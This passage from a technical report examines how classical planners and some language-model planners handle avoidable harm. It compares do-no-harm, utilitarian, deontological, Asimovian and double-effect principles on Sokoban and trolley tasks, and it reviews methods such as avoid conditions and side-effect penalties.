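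In planning, the closest equivalent to a limited resource is the number of steps. Avoiding harm often takes extra steps, and an optimal planner leaves out every step it can. But it can't shorten a plan indefinitely, so there's no pressure to keep sacrificing other things without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get better results when they assume an efficient robot, which never changes the world more than its objective requires. An optimal planner also avoids unnecessary actions, but when plans tie on cost, it can choose one that makes unnecessary changes. With the player on b1 and the cat on a2, an efficient robot would have to spare the cat, because it could reach the same goal at the same cost with one fewer change.

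The theorems in *Counterfactual harm* come closer to fitting a planner. They build on an example in which half the patients with a disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the rest. With either treatment, 80% survive. But half of the 20% who die from the second treatment would have survived without it, so it has an expected harm of 0.1, while the first has none. A program that compares only survival rates would rank the two treatments equally.

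Richens and colleagues call an objective based on survival rates factual because it depends on what the agent does and what then happens, but not on what would have happened otherwise. They prove that every factual objective leads to needless harm in some version of the environment, meaning that another action would be at least as good for the person and cause less expected harm. The proof assumes that there is a single decision, that there are no hidden common causes, and that how well off the person is depends at least partly on outcomes, not just on which action the agent chooses.

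A goal with action costs is a factual objective, and choosing a whole plan can count as a single decision, so the result plausibly extends to unmodified planners. On the small board, for example, minimising cost is harmless when the cat is on b2, but if the cat moves to a2, the same objective leads to its death even though the detour was available. However, the theorem only guarantees that some harmful environment exists. Benninger's "unlikely" concerns how common such environments are, which the theorem does not address.

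The example with the two treatments also relies on chance, which classical planning excludes. If the doctor knew exactly what each treatment would do to a patient, choosing the best outcome for them could never leave them worse off than no treatment, because no treatment would be one of the options. An unmodified planner causes harm simply because its costs leave out the cat's life.

### Tasks with nothing to harm

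Benninger's claim may not hold for many standard planning tasks, because they contain nothing that can be harmed. Helmert's example with the parcels has no fact that anyone would mark as harmful, and the Sokoban tasks from the planning competition had no cats or trains until Benninger added them. If a task has no harmful facts, every plan satisfies the do-no-harm principle. Plans from unmodified planners may therefore be very likely to satisfy it on benchmark tasks as their designers wrote them. The claim is more plausible for Benninger's modified Sokoban tasks, which he designed to include harm.

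A plan that passes for this reason may still be dangerous to carry out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) points out that any model of a complex real-world setting is inevitably incomplete, whether people write it by hand or a machine learns it.

Even if a task includes possible harms, whether a plan breaks do-no-harm depends on what the modeller counts as harm. Klassen and colleagues ran ordinary planning, which ignores side effects, on 12 tasks in which several agents share an environment. All 12 plans prevented at least one other agent from reaching a goal in the way it had intended, but only five made another agent's goal impossible to reach. Two of those five tasks were copies of another of the five, with irrelevant objects added.

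Klassen and colleagues also chose domains in which agents could get in each other's way, so the tasks were not a random sample. They are reluctant to generalise about the number of side effects because it depends heavily on the domain, including how many actions are irreversible and how closely the agents' goals are connected.

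## What did unmodified planners do when harm could be avoided?

Benninger's experiment is the most direct test of his claim that planners that ignore harm are unlikely to satisfy do-no-harm. He ran plain A* on four Sokoban tasks that each have a permissible solution, and all four plans violated do-no-harm.

### The four Sokoban tasks

Benninger started from the Sokoban domain of the 2008 International Planning Competition and added the cat and the trains. Each of the player's actions, including waiting, has a cost of 1.

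In Problem 1, the player has to push a crate onto the track and can prevent the crash with one extra push. The train passes at step 7. Problem 2 has a cat and a train that crashes at step 6 whatever the player does. In Problem 3, the player only has to get the right-hand crate onto a target, and the short way kills the cat. Problem 4 is Problem 3 with an added train that is certain to crash at step 1.

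| | Cost of A*'s plan | Cost of cheapest permissible plan found | Avoidable harm in A*'s plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 8 | 10 | Train crash |
| Problem 2 | 7 | 9 | Dead cat |
| Problem 3 | 5 | 22 | Dead cat |
| Problem 4 | 5 | 22 | Dead cat |

In Problems 2 and 4, a train crashes under both plans, but this harm is unavoidable, so the verdict depends on the cat alone.

All four of A*'s plans fail the empty-plan test. If the player does nothing, the train in Problem 1 passes safely, and the cat survives in the other three problems. The verdicts therefore do not depend on how the modeller words the actions.

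Benninger ran A* with two heuristics and got the same costs with both. The FF heuristic estimates the remaining cost by solving a simplified task in which actions can make facts true but never make them false. The blind heuristic gives 0 for goal states and 1 for all others, so A* examines states almost exactly in order of the cost so far.

The permissible plans came from modified versions of A*. Benninger describes them as optimal among permissible plans, although he notes that his moral search does not guarantee this in general. The best evidence that they are optimal comes from verification-only search, which is ordinary A* with a check on each plan that reaches the goal. With the blind heuristic, it goes through plans in order of cost, and it produced the same four figures.

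Part of the cost in Problems 1 and 2 comes from the timetable, because the goal cannot hold until the last train has passed. Every solution to Problem 1 costs at least 7 and every solution to Problem 2 at least 6, even if the player mostly waits. The cost difference of 2 between the plans is therefore more informative than their cost ratio. In Problem 1, that difference would be consistent with one extra push and one step back.

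### Could A* have passed?

A* was certain to fail on these boards because it returns an optimal plan, and Benninger designed each task so that every permissible plan is suboptimal. The result confirms that the boards contain the harmful shortcuts he intended, but it could hardly have counted against his claim.

Any plan that costs less than the lowest-cost permissible plan must be impermissible, so the costs also let us predict some results for planners that are not optimal. In Problem 3, every plan that costs less than 22 is impermissible. A planner that guarantees only a cost of at most four times the minimum would produce a plan costing at most 20 on Problem 3, and that plan would certainly kill the cat. On Problem 1, the same guarantee allows a cost of up to 32, and the planner may or may not prevent the crash.

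The experiment is weak evidence about planning tasks in general. It comes from a student report, and one person designed all four problems, two of which are nearly the same board. Benninger wanted tasks on which a moral planner would behave differently from an ordinary one, so he had no reason to include boards where the optimal plan is harmless. The experiment shows that A* can cause avoidable harm in tasks with a permissible solution, but not how often it does.

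Benninger also reports one result from another classical planner, Iterated Width. This planner discards any state that contains no new fact or new small combination of facts, and doesn't estimate how far a state is from the goal. On the board with two crates where one crate starts on the track, it returned an impermissible plan with both the standard and the rewritten actions.

This is weaker evidence than the A* results because the train on that board would also crash if the player stood still. Whether Iterated Width caused harm or failed to prevent it therefore depends on the disputed question of how to word the actions.

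### The rejected plans

When verification-only search finds a plan that reaches the goal but is impermissible, it rejects the plan and continues. Benninger counted the goal-reaching plans that the search produced, up to and including the first permissible one.

| | FF heuristic | Blind heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 22 | 5 |
| Problem 2 | 29 | 4 |
| Problem 3 | 1,778 | 1,638 |
| Problem 4 | 5,619 | 4,674 |

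With the FF heuristic, for example, the search rejected 1,777 plans for Problem 3 before it accepted one. The search produces plans roughly from shortest to longest, not at random, so this doesn't mean that only one in 1,778 plans is permissible. With the blind heuristic, it has to go through the plans with 5 to 21 actions, none of which can be permissible, before it reaches those with 22. The count therefore mostly reflects how many ways there are to reach the goal in fewer than 22 actions. In Problems 1 and 2, where the shortest permissible plan is only two actions longer than the shortest plan, the blind search rejected four and three plans, respectively.

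Many of the rejected plans are also variations on the same one. On the small board with the player on a1 and the cat on a2, the first plan that reaches the goal has the player go over the cat and push the crate onto the target. The search rejects this plan but has to continue from its final state, because a later action might undo the harm. If the player then steps back to a3, the crate is still on the target and the cat is still dead, which gives a second impermissible plan. Walking on to a2 or b3 gives two more. The search can therefore reject up to four plans before it accepts the detour, though the cat dies the same way in each. On Benninger's boards, even a pause leads to a new state, because each state includes the time step.

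Problem 4 gives another reason to distrust the counts as a measure of how rare permissible plans are. It adds a crash that the player cannot prevent. The minimum cost of a permissible plan stays at 22, but the counts are roughly three times as high as in Problem 3.

### Side effects on other agents

Benninger built his boards to test a moral planner. The paper with the oil-leaking truck gives a second set of results on ordinary planners, mostly on tasks adapted from planning competitions. In it, Klassen and colleagues study how one agent's plan affects the options of other agents who share the environment. They don't use the do-no-harm principle.

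They reason that whether a side effect is good or bad often depends on who is affected. If a robot finishes its work still holding a screwdriver, this may suit the robot but not the next person who needs the screwdriver. It would not be enough for the robot to protect its own options, because a tall robot can retrieve something it leaves on a high shelf even when shorter agents cannot.

The paper defines three kinds of side effect:

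- A fluent side effect is a fact that the plan changed although the goal did not ask for the change. ("Fluent" is a planning term for a fact that can change.)
- A goal side effect occurs when another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't reach it afterwards.
- A policy side effect occurs when another agent can no longer reach a goal by the particular course of action it had in mind, whether or not it has another way.

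To measure goal side effects, someone has to list the goals other agents might have. Each goal gets a weight, and a plan's score is the total weight of the goals it makes unreachable. A weight can represent how likely an agent is to pursue the goal next, or how important it is to keep the option open. In the experiments all weights are 1, so the score is the number of goals the plan makes unreachable.

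In the truck's environment, the list has three goals: the beaver's tree and wood, and the raccoon's fountain. The direct route blocks all three, for a score of 3. The plan that cleans three squares blocks only the wood, for a score of 1. The raccoon can still reach the fountain, but not by its original path, so this plan has a policy side effect on the raccoon but no goal side effect.

### Turning side effects into action costs

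To find plans with few side effects, Klassen and colleagues rewrite the task so that side effects cost something, then give the new task to an existing planner. For goal side effects, a solution to the rewritten task runs as follows:

1. The truck drives to the factory, cleaning squares if it likes. All of its actions are free.
2. A special action saves a copy of the resulting state.
3. The planner picks a goal from the list, say the beaver reaching the tree, and moves the beaver. If the beaver gets there, a free action ticks the goal off. Otherwise the planner can use a different action that strikes the goal out, which costs as much as the goal's weight.
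4. Another action restores the saved state, and the planner continues with the next goal on the list.

The rewritten task is complete when every goal on the list has a tick or a strike. After the direct route, the planner has to strike out all three goals, for a penalty of 3. After the plan with cleaning, it can tick off the tree and the fountain and has to strike out only the wood, for a penalty of 1. The solution with the lowest penalty therefore begins with a plan for the truck that blocks as few goals as possible. Klassen and colleagues prove that this always holds, as long as the other agents could reach every listed goal at the start.

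Since the truck's own actions carry no penalty in the rewritten task, the planner will add a detour of any length to save a single goal.

The versions for the other two kinds of side effect are simpler. For fluent side effects, after the truck has arrived, the planner adds a penalty of 1 for each fact that has changed and isn't part of the goal. For policy side effects, the program works backwards through the other agent's intended plan, computing what must be true for the last action to succeed, then the last two, and so on. If any of these conditions holds once the truck has finished, the other agent can still carry out the rest of its plan from that point, so the planner adds no penalty.

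### What the ordinary plans blocked

Of the 12 tasks that Klassen and colleagues tested, one is the truck task and 11 come from three competition domains. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues explain in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* how they divided these domains among several agents. In the storage domain, the agents are hoists that move crates from containers into depots. In zenotravel, they are aircraft that carry passengers. In floortile, they are robots that paint patterns on a floor. Robots cannot stand on painted tiles, so one robot can easily shut another out. Only one agent acts in each task, and the question is what the others could do afterwards.

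Without the two storage tasks that are copies of a third, ten tasks remain, with 27 goals and 52 intended plans of agents who might act next. These are the totals for each way of planning:

| Planning method | Facts changed without being in the goal | Intended plans blocked (of 52) | Goals made unreachable (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Fewest changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
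| Fewest blocked plans | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Fewest lost goals | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Ordinary planning made six goals unreachable. Five of those losses were avoidable, because a different plan achieved the acting agent's goal without causing them. The unavoidable loss was one of the animal goals. All six losses came from three of the ten tasks: the truck task, one floortile task and one storage task. In every task, the ordinary plan disrupted at least two intended plans.

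The ordinary planner was a configuration of Fast Downward that looks for lowest-cost plans. If a task has several such plans, the number of lost goals may depend on which one the planner returns. The results table omits plan lengths, so readers can't tell whether the five avoidable losses saved the acting agent any effort, as the deaths of Benninger's cats did, or whether an equally short harmless plan existed.

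Changing as few facts as possible did not reliably protect other agents. In the truck's task, it reduced the changed facts from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three animal goals. In one floortile task, it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left reachable. Counting facts treats every change as equally bad, so a planner can avoid several trivial changes by making one that prevents another agent from reaching its goal.

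The methods that account for harm each took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning. The search for plans with the fewest lost goals usually took longest, because the planner also has to work out what the other agents could do.

Klassen and colleagues name further limits of their method. It considers only the next goal someone might pursue, not a series of goals. It assumes that the other agents wait until the first has finished. It also protects only the goals on the list, so a robot may disrupt other goals while preserving those. Somebody could also reverse the method to find plans that obstruct other agents as much as possible.

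### Would these plans break do-no-harm?

The paper's results can be roughly translated into verdicts under the do-no-harm principle, though the paper itself does not judge any plan that way. Suppose a modeller adds a harmful fact for each lost goal, such as "the beaver can no longer reach the tree". Every goal on the list was reachable at the start and stays reachable if the agent does nothing, so a plan that makes one unreachable fails the empty-plan test. Under this reading, the ordinary plans break the principle in three of the ten distinct tasks and satisfy it in the other seven.

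In the floortile and storage tasks, a moral planner could have found a permissible plan instead. In the truck's task, it would have to report that there is no solution, because the lowest possible score is 1, meaning that every plan that gets the truck to the factory prevents the animals from achieving at least one goal. The method of Klassen and colleagues returns the plan that does the least damage, which is more useful if the truck has to make the trip anyway.

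The translation also depends on defining harm as lost goals. If the modeller counted disrupted plans instead, all ten ordinary plans would fail. It seems too strict to call it harm when a raccoon has to take another path to the fountain, but a pilot or a hoist operator might reasonably object to having to replan their day.

Three failures in ten is a lower rate than Benninger's four in four, and probably closer to what happens when nobody designs each board around a shortcut. We still can't use it to estimate how often unmodified planners break do-no-harm in general, because agents easily get in each other's way in the domains tested.

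### Language models as planners

Recent studies have tested language models on a similar question. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 243 household tasks, such as boiling a potato. The scenes contain 12 potential hazards on average, such as a metal spoon in a microwave, and every task has at least one safe plan. A simulator checks for hazards before each action and again at the end.

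Without safety advice, Gemini-3-pro completed 93.4% of the tasks but only 35.8% safely, so more than 60% of its successful plans involved a hazard. Safety guidelines, examples of safe plans and a round of self-review raised the share of tasks completed safely to 78.2%. The standard is strict, since even leaving a cabinet open counts as a hazard.

In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the model that reached the goal most often, out of 23 tested, failed to reach it on only 0.4% of the harder tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. Safe plans in this benchmark typically need one more action than dangerous ones, and models tended to be less safe when the safe plan needed more extra actions.

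These models are not classical planners and don't search for the cheapest plan, so their failure rates can't stand in for those of A*.

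## Would another moral principle accept the same plans?

A plan that breaks do-no-harm may be acceptable under another moral principle. Lindner and colleagues define five more principles for plans, and four of them permit the agent to pull the lever in the trolley task. Neither they nor Benninger applied these principles to Sokoban, so the verdicts on the cat in this section are this report's own application of the definitions.

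The exercise uses the small board, with the player on a1 and the cat on a2, and the three-action plan that goes over the cat. It assumes that the fact "cat = dead" has utility −1, that all other facts and all actions have utility 0, and that no later action requires the cat to be dead. The second assumption fits Benninger's files, where he marked only outcomes as bad. Under the same assumptions, the verdicts also hold for the plan that A* returned for Benninger's Problem 3.

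### Deontology

Under the deontological principle, a plan is permissible if none of its actions has negative utility, whatever the outcome. Pulling the lever has utility 0, so the principle permits it. In the footbridge version, Lindner and colleagues give the push a utility of −1, so the principle forbids it.

The route over the cat takes two moves and a push of a crate, all with utility 0, so deontology permits it. A modeller could reverse this verdict by giving the step from a1 to a2 a negative value. Lindner and colleagues deliberately let modellers value an action independently of its effects, so a neutral step with a bad result is not a mistake in their framework. But the verdict then depends entirely on how the modeller valued each action beforehand, and deontology permits the plan by default if the modeller never considered those values.

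Marking the step as bad also becomes impractical if actions refer only to directions, as in Benninger's rewritten model. "Move right" is then a single action that kills the cat when taken from one square and is harmless from the others. Giving it a negative value would forbid every move to the right.

### Utilitarianism

The utilitarian principle adds up the utilities of all facts in a plan's final state and permits the plan only if no reachable state has a higher total. In the trolley task, a survivor counts as +1 and a death as −1. Pulling the lever gives 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4, so the principle permits pulling the lever and forbids doing nothing. The comparison has to leave out states from before the tram has run. Otherwise the initial state, in which all six people are alive, would have the highest total, 6.

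Utilitarianism forbids the plan that kills the cat, because that plan ends with a total of −1 and the detour ends with 0. Giving the crate's position a high value would not change this, because the detour also puts the crate on the target.

If the cat sat on a3, every plan that reaches the goal would kill it. If a crate on the target is worth *v*, such a plan ends with a total value of *v* − 1, while doing nothing ends with 0. Utilitarianism then permits killing the cat if *v* is at least 1. So it agrees with do-no-harm about needless harm, but not always about harm that the goal requires.

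### The Asimovian principle

Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm by doing nothing. The version for plans accepts a plan only if no alternative plan could have prevented any harmful fact in its final state. The alternatives do not have to reach the goal. If they had to, pulling the lever would be acceptable, because nothing else saves the five.

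Pulling the lever violates the principle because the one man would have lived if the agent had done nothing. Doing nothing also violates it, because the agent could have saved the five. The principle applies to each harm separately and provides no way to weigh one against another, so the agent has no permissible option.

Lindner and colleagues prove that every plan that passes the Asimovian principle also passes do-no-harm. Sub-plans are among the alternatives, so if no alternative prevents a harm, no sub-plan does either. The Asimovian principle therefore forbids every plan that breaks do-no-harm, including the route over the cat.

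Do-no-harm also permits some plans that the Asimovian principle forbids. For example, it permits the robot at the railway to leave crate A on the track and move B and C onto it, because the train crashes in every sub-plan. The Asimovian principle forbids this because the robot could have cleared A away and stopped.

### No harm as a means

Some people accept harm as a side effect but not as a means to a goal. To test whether a plan uses harm as a means, Lindner and colleagues keep the plan's actions but delete the harm from their effects. If the plan then no longer reaches its goal, the harm was a means and the plan is impermissible.

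On the footbridge, the push makes the man fall onto the track. If he did not fall, the tram would continue and kill the five, so his death is a means of saving them. In the lever version, the five would survive even if the man on the side track also survived. His death does not help save them, so the principle permits pulling the lever.

The principle also permits the plan that kills the cat, even though the plan is just two moves shorter than one that spares it, because the death is not a means to the goal. If the step onto a2 left the cat alive, the player would still arrive on a2, walk to a3 and push the crate. If the modeller had instead split the step into two actions, "kill the cat" and "enter the square", and made the cat's death a precondition of the second, the plan would not get the player to the crate without the death. The killing would then be a means, and the principle would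 forbid the plan, although the cat dies in both models.

The full definition considers deleting the effect from every possible subset of the actions. Lindner and colleagues explain why with two examples about neutral effects. If a lamp and a candle both light a room, an object in it stays visible until both sources are gone, so deleting one effect at a time is not enough. Deleting all of them at once can also mislead, because if an agent presses a toggle switch twice, the light ends in the same state with both presses removed, but in a different state with just one removed.

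This principle is more lenient than do-no-harm in the trolley task, but Lindner and colleagues construct a case in which it is stricter. In a concrete version of that case, an action turns on a lamp and starts a gas leak. A controller then reaches the goal if the lamp and the leak are both on or both off, and afterwards it starts the leak in any case. The gas leaks at the end whatever the agent does, so do-no-harm permits the action. But if the action turned on the lamp without starting the leak, the two would not match and the goal would fail. The leak is therefore a means to the goal, so this principle forbids the action.

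### Double effect

The principle of double effect combines several of these ideas. A plan has to meet five conditions:

1. None of its actions has negative utility.
2. At least one goal fact has positive utility.
3. No goal fact has negative utility.
4. No harm in the final state is a means to the goal.
5. The utilities in the final state add up to more than zero.

Pulling the lever meets all five conditions. The goal that the five people stay alive is worth 5, and the total value at the end is 4. The push on the footbridge fails the first and fourth conditions.

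The route over the cat fails the second and fifth conditions of double effect, because a crate on a target has no moral value unless the modeller gives it some, and the final total is −1. The harmless detour fails the same two conditions, since its total is 0. As the board stands, double effect forbids every plan, so its rejection of the fatal route has little to do with the cat.

If the modeller values the crate's position at 2, both routes pass. The route over the cat then totals 1 and the detour totals 2, but double effect, unlike utilitarianism, does not require the best outcome. Positive facts unrelated to the plan also count towards the total, so a second cat, asleep in a corner and worth +2 while alive, would help the player meet the fifth condition.

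### The verdicts and what they cost to check

| Principle | Pulling the lever | Walking over the cat | Checking a finished plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-no-harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Deontology | Permitted | Permitted, unless the step itself has negative utility | Polynomial time |
| Utilitarianism | Permitted | Forbidden | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian principle | Forbidden | Forbidden | PSPACE-complete |
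| No harm as a means | Permitted | Permitted, unless a later action needs the cat dead | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden, unless the crate on the target is worth more than 1 | co-NP-complete |

How long it takes to check a plan depends on what the plan must be compared with. Deontology requires no comparison, so a program only has to read through the actions once. Do-no-harm and the ban on harm as a means require comparing the plan with reduced versions of itself, and the number of these versions can double with each additional action or effect. The time needed to check double effect depends mainly on its fourth condition, since the other four are quick to check.

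Judging a plan by utilitarianism or the Asimovian principle requires comparing it with everything else the agent could have done. Lindner and colleagues show that this is PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as deciding whether a planning task has a plan at all. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of co-NP.

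The proof for utilitarianism starts with an arbitrary planning task and adds two prizes worth 1 each. An agent can collect the first at any time but the second only after reaching the task's original goal. A plan that collects only the first prize is impermissible exactly when the original task has a solution, because the agent could then reach a better state by collecting both. Judging such plans is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a planning task has a solution.

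An ordinary planner can do the Asimovian check. For each harm at the end of the plan, the planner gets a new task whose only goal is to avoid that harm. The plan fails the check if any of these tasks has a solution. For the cat, the new goal is "cat = alive", and the empty plan solves it, so the original plan fails.

### Explaining a verdict

Because the principles disagree, a user who is told only that a plan is "impermissible" learns little. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, sketch a system that answers questions of the form "Why this rather than that?". In their example, a care robot wants an elderly man named Frank to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie that its owners will decommission it if he does not stay healthy. A human moderator who sees a plan with the lie can ask about begging instead. The system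 then makes a new plan that must include begging, judges both plans by a principle the moderator picks, and reports the difference. Under deontology, the plan with the lie is impermissible because lying is bad, and the one with begging is permissible because begging is not.

Krarup and colleagues (2022) describe how the program finds its reasons. Suppose a plan has three actions and the second and third are bad. Either one is enough for deontology to forbid the plan, so naming one would explain the verdict. But someone who wants to repair the plan needs to know both, because removing only one leaves it impermissible.

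In another of the paper's examples, a railway conductor's planning system follows do-no-harm and refrains from pulling the lever. When the conductor asks why, the system temporarily drops the moral requirement, since no plan that includes the pull is permissible. It produces the forbidden plan and explains that pulling would cause one death, while refraining would not cause the five deaths. The conductor then asks the same question under utilitarianism, is told that saving five lives is better than saving one, and decides to pull the lever.

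Krarup and colleagues tested whether such explanations help by recruiting 300 people online. They analysed 245 people's answers, excluding those who finished suspiciously fast or slowly. Each participant read the lever version of the trolley problem with a robot's verdict and a one-sentence reason based on deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm. Three of the six groups also read a verdict on not pulling the lever. Participants then predicted how the same robot would judge the footbridge version, regardless of their own view.

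People who had read a utilitarian reason thought it more likely that the robot would approve of the push than people who had read either of the other reasons. The comparison with deontology is the most informative because, among participants who read only about the pull, the utilitarian and deontology groups had both seen the robot permit it. Since the verdict was the same, they must have used the reason to reach different predictions about the push. The do-no-harm group had seen the robot forbid the pull, and might have predicted another refusal from that alone.

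Adding the verdict on the alternative made no statistically significant difference. Every group got some explanation, so the study cannot show how much a reason improves people's predictions. It also covered only two closely related dilemmas with a single action each. The authors note that longer plans, or principles with several conditions such as double effect, may be harder to convey.

### Is do-no-harm too strict?

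The obvious objection to do-no-harm as the standard for acceptable plans is that it forbids saving five people when doing so kills one. It also treats the lever and footbridge cases alike, though Lindner and colleagues remark that many people judge them very differently. The principles that rule out using harm as a means capture that difference.

In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, a review of how computer scientists have used ethical principles, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) raise the related problem that do-no-harm alone gives no clear guidance where harm is inevitable. This is true of the informal rule that one must never inflict harm, but not of the formal definition, which always permits doing nothing. The complaint fits the Asimovian principle better, because that principle can forbid every option, including inaction.

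Woodgate and Ajmeri also find problems with all the alternatives. Utilitarianism can sacrifice a few people to benefit the rest, deontology can overlook likely consequences, and double effect tolerates serious harm as long as nobody intends it. They suggest weighing several principles against each other. More recently, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, consider agents that must plan under uncertainty when moral theories may give conflicting judgements.

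A defender of do-no-harm can reply that a machine should not make that trade unasked, even if a person may pull the lever. Lindner and colleagues cite Nathalie Nevejans, who wrote about European civil law rules for robots in 2016, for the stronger view that a moral agent should avoid causing harm at all. There are good reasons for the weaker view. The tram is certain to kill the five in the planning task, but outside the model this is a prediction, and if it is wrong, the machine has killed a man without saving anyone. The values that justify the trade are also just numbers that a modeller entered.

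An unmodified planner does not use those numbers. It pulls the lever because its goal is that the five survive. If the tram were heading for the one man and the goal were to save him, it would pull the lever and kill the five. Deontology and the ban on harm as a means would permit that plan too, while utilitarianism and double effect would forbid it. So when an unmodified planner makes a defensible trade, it does so because of the goal someone chose for it.

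Somebody asked the machine to save the five in the trolley task, but that does not mean they asked for the trade. The person who set the goal may not know about the man on the side track, and a goal to save five people does not by itself permit killing someone else.

The objection is much weaker in the case of the cat. Its death saves only two moves, and even utilitarianism, the view that most readily allows trading harms, rules out the plan. The two principles that permit the plan do so because one doesn't consider outcomes and the other considers only whether the death was useful. So when a plan without avoidable harm exists, as in all four of Benninger's tasks, the strictness of do-no-harm is a weak reason to excuse a planner for missing it.

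Do-no-harm is more plausible as a rule about when a machine may act without asking than as a definition of what is acceptable. The conductor's system works this way, refraining by default unless a person who has heard the reasons overrules it. How serious a drawback this is depends on whether there is time to ask. The oil-leaking truck cannot reach its factory without cutting some animal off from something it needs, so it would have to wait for approval, which is a minor nuisance. If nobody can answer before the tram arrives, the designers have to decide in advance, and choosing do-no-harm then means accepting the five deaths.

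## How can a planner be made to take harm into account?

The smallest change is to edit the task rather than the planner. On the small board, adding "cat = alive" to the goal makes A* take the bottom row. Wherever the modeller can list the harmful facts, the goal can likewise require each of them to be false at the end. Every plan for that goal ends without harm, so it satisfies the do-no-harm principle and needs no further check.

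An optimal planner still returns an optimal plan for its goal. Its heuristic now takes the cat into account, because it estimates the distance to the whole goal, which includes the cat being alive. No action revives a dead cat, so once the cat dies, even the simplified task that the FF heuristic solves has no solution, and the planner can discard the state immediately.

In Benninger's Problems 1 and 3, doing nothing leads to no harm, so the permissible plans are exactly those that achieve the new goal. An ordinary optimal planner given that goal would return plans of cost 10 and 22, as his moral planner did.

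In Problems 2 and 4, a train crashes whatever the player does, so a planner whose goal rules out the crash finds no plan, although permissible plans of cost 9 and 22 exist. A modeller can avoid this by simulating what happens if the agent does nothing, then writing a goal that rules out only the harms that would not occur in that case. For Problems 2 and 4, that leaves only the harm to the cat. This looser goal never excludes a permissible plan, but it allows some impermissible ones. The robot that clears crate A off the railway and then puts B and C on the track would meet it, because the train would also have crashed without the robot. Any plan found with the looser goal therefore still needs the full check.

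The strict goal can also require more than do-no-harm does. On Benninger's board with two crates, one of which starts on the track, the strict goal forces the player to rescue the train, though do-no-harm never requires a rescue.

Both goals constrain only the final state, so they allow harm that the agent repairs before the plan ends. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding to the task a counter that goes up whenever the plan triggers a danger. Removing the danger afterwards does not lower the count, so a limit on its final value covers the whole plan.

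### Putting a price on harm

A planner that must return a plan even when harm is unavoidable can treat harm as a cost, as Klassen and colleagues do with side effects. The penalty is hard to set, however. In Benninger's Problem 3, a penalty of 10 for the cat's death raises the cost of the fatal plan from 5 to 15. The plan that spares the cat costs 22, so A* still returns the fatal one. Only a penalty above 17 saves the cat, and the modeller cannot know this without solving the task both ways.

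Kolker and colleagues measure cost and harm on separate scales. Because outcomes are uncertain, their planner looks for policies, which prescribe an action for each situation that might arise. It drops policies whose expected cost reaches a fixed budget. Among the rest, it keeps those that no other policy beats in every respect, scores how unacceptable each one is under several moral theories, and returns the least unacceptable. Expected cost only breaks ties. Under such a rule, the plan for Problem 3 would spare the cat if the budget were above 22 and kill it otherwise. The modeller still has to choose a number, but deciding how much avoiding harm may cost is easier than deciding how many moves a cat is worth.

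### Forbidding harmful states

Some dangers must be avoided throughout a plan, not just in its final state. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks with an avoid condition φ, a formula that must be false in every state the plan passes through, including the initial state.

The obvious way to enforce this is to compile φ into the task by adding "φ is false" to the precondition of every action and to the goal. An ordinary planner then returns only plans in which φ is never true. If φ is "cat = dead", the player on the small board can still step onto the cat, because the cat is alive just before. After that, no action's precondition is met and the goal does not hold, so the search abandons that branch.

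Steinmetz and colleagues tried two other compilations. One adds to the task a small automaton that checks φ between actions and blocks all further actions once φ has been true. The other defines a new fact, "avoid", that holds whenever φ does, and adds its negation to the actions' preconditions and the goal.

The alternative to rewriting the task is to modify the search to discard every state in which φ holds. This pruning is simple, but the planner detects a dangerous state only when the search reaches it. Suppose the cat sits on a3, where the player has to stand to push the crate. The player can move among the other five free squares without hurting the cat, so a planner that prunes only on φ has to explore all those positions before it can conclude that no harmless plan exists.

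Steinmetz and colleagues mainly contribute methods for spotting such hopeless states earlier. One method looks for traps, which are sets of states from which the agent cannot reach the goal without making φ true. Here, the states with the crate on a4 and the player anywhere but a3 form a trap, because none of them is a goal state and the only way out is to step on the cat. The initial state is in the trap, so the planner can stop before searching. A program can build traps in advance from small combinations of facts, or learn them during the search by generalising from the dead ends it reaches.

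The experiment used 573 solvable tasks and 290 unsolvable ones, with 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each. These are the numbers of tasks solved:

| How the planner handles φ | Find any plan (573) | Find a cheapest plan (573) | Prove that there is no plan (290) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled into preconditions | 43 | 34 | 37 |
| Compiled into an automaton | 93 | 110 | 40 |
| Compiled into a derived fact | 152 | not supported | 65 |
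| Discards states where φ holds | 271 | 192 | 83 |
| Also discards traps, some built in advance and some learned | 279 | 198 | 139 |

Compilation did badly mainly because of how Fast Downward translates formulas. Many of the tasks forbid combinations of roads. If φ lists 20 forbidden pairs, a plan must leave out at least one road from each pair, and there are 2^20 (about a million) ways to choose one from each. The translator may write out all of these choices, and with the first compilation it does so again for every action.

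This problem should not arise for most moral tasks. Avoiding both "cat = dead" and "train = crashed" means the cat is alive and the train has not crashed, so there is only one alternative rather than a million. Compilation would probably work well on Benninger's boards.

The benefit of traps is more likely to carry over. They add little to simple pruning on solvable tasks, but they helped the planner prove that no plan exists in 56 more tasks. A modeller who forbids all harm may well make a task unsolvable without realising it, and it is then useful to find that out quickly. The size of the gain depends on the tasks, though, and Steinmetz and colleagues built the unsolvable ones to make φ matter a great deal.

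An avoid condition is much stricter than do-no-harm. The nursing robot could not change the oxygen bottle, because doing so would briefly leave the patient without oxygen. If gas is already leaking at the start, the initial state breaks the condition, so no plan is acceptable, not even one in which the robot closes the valve.

### Rules about the order of events

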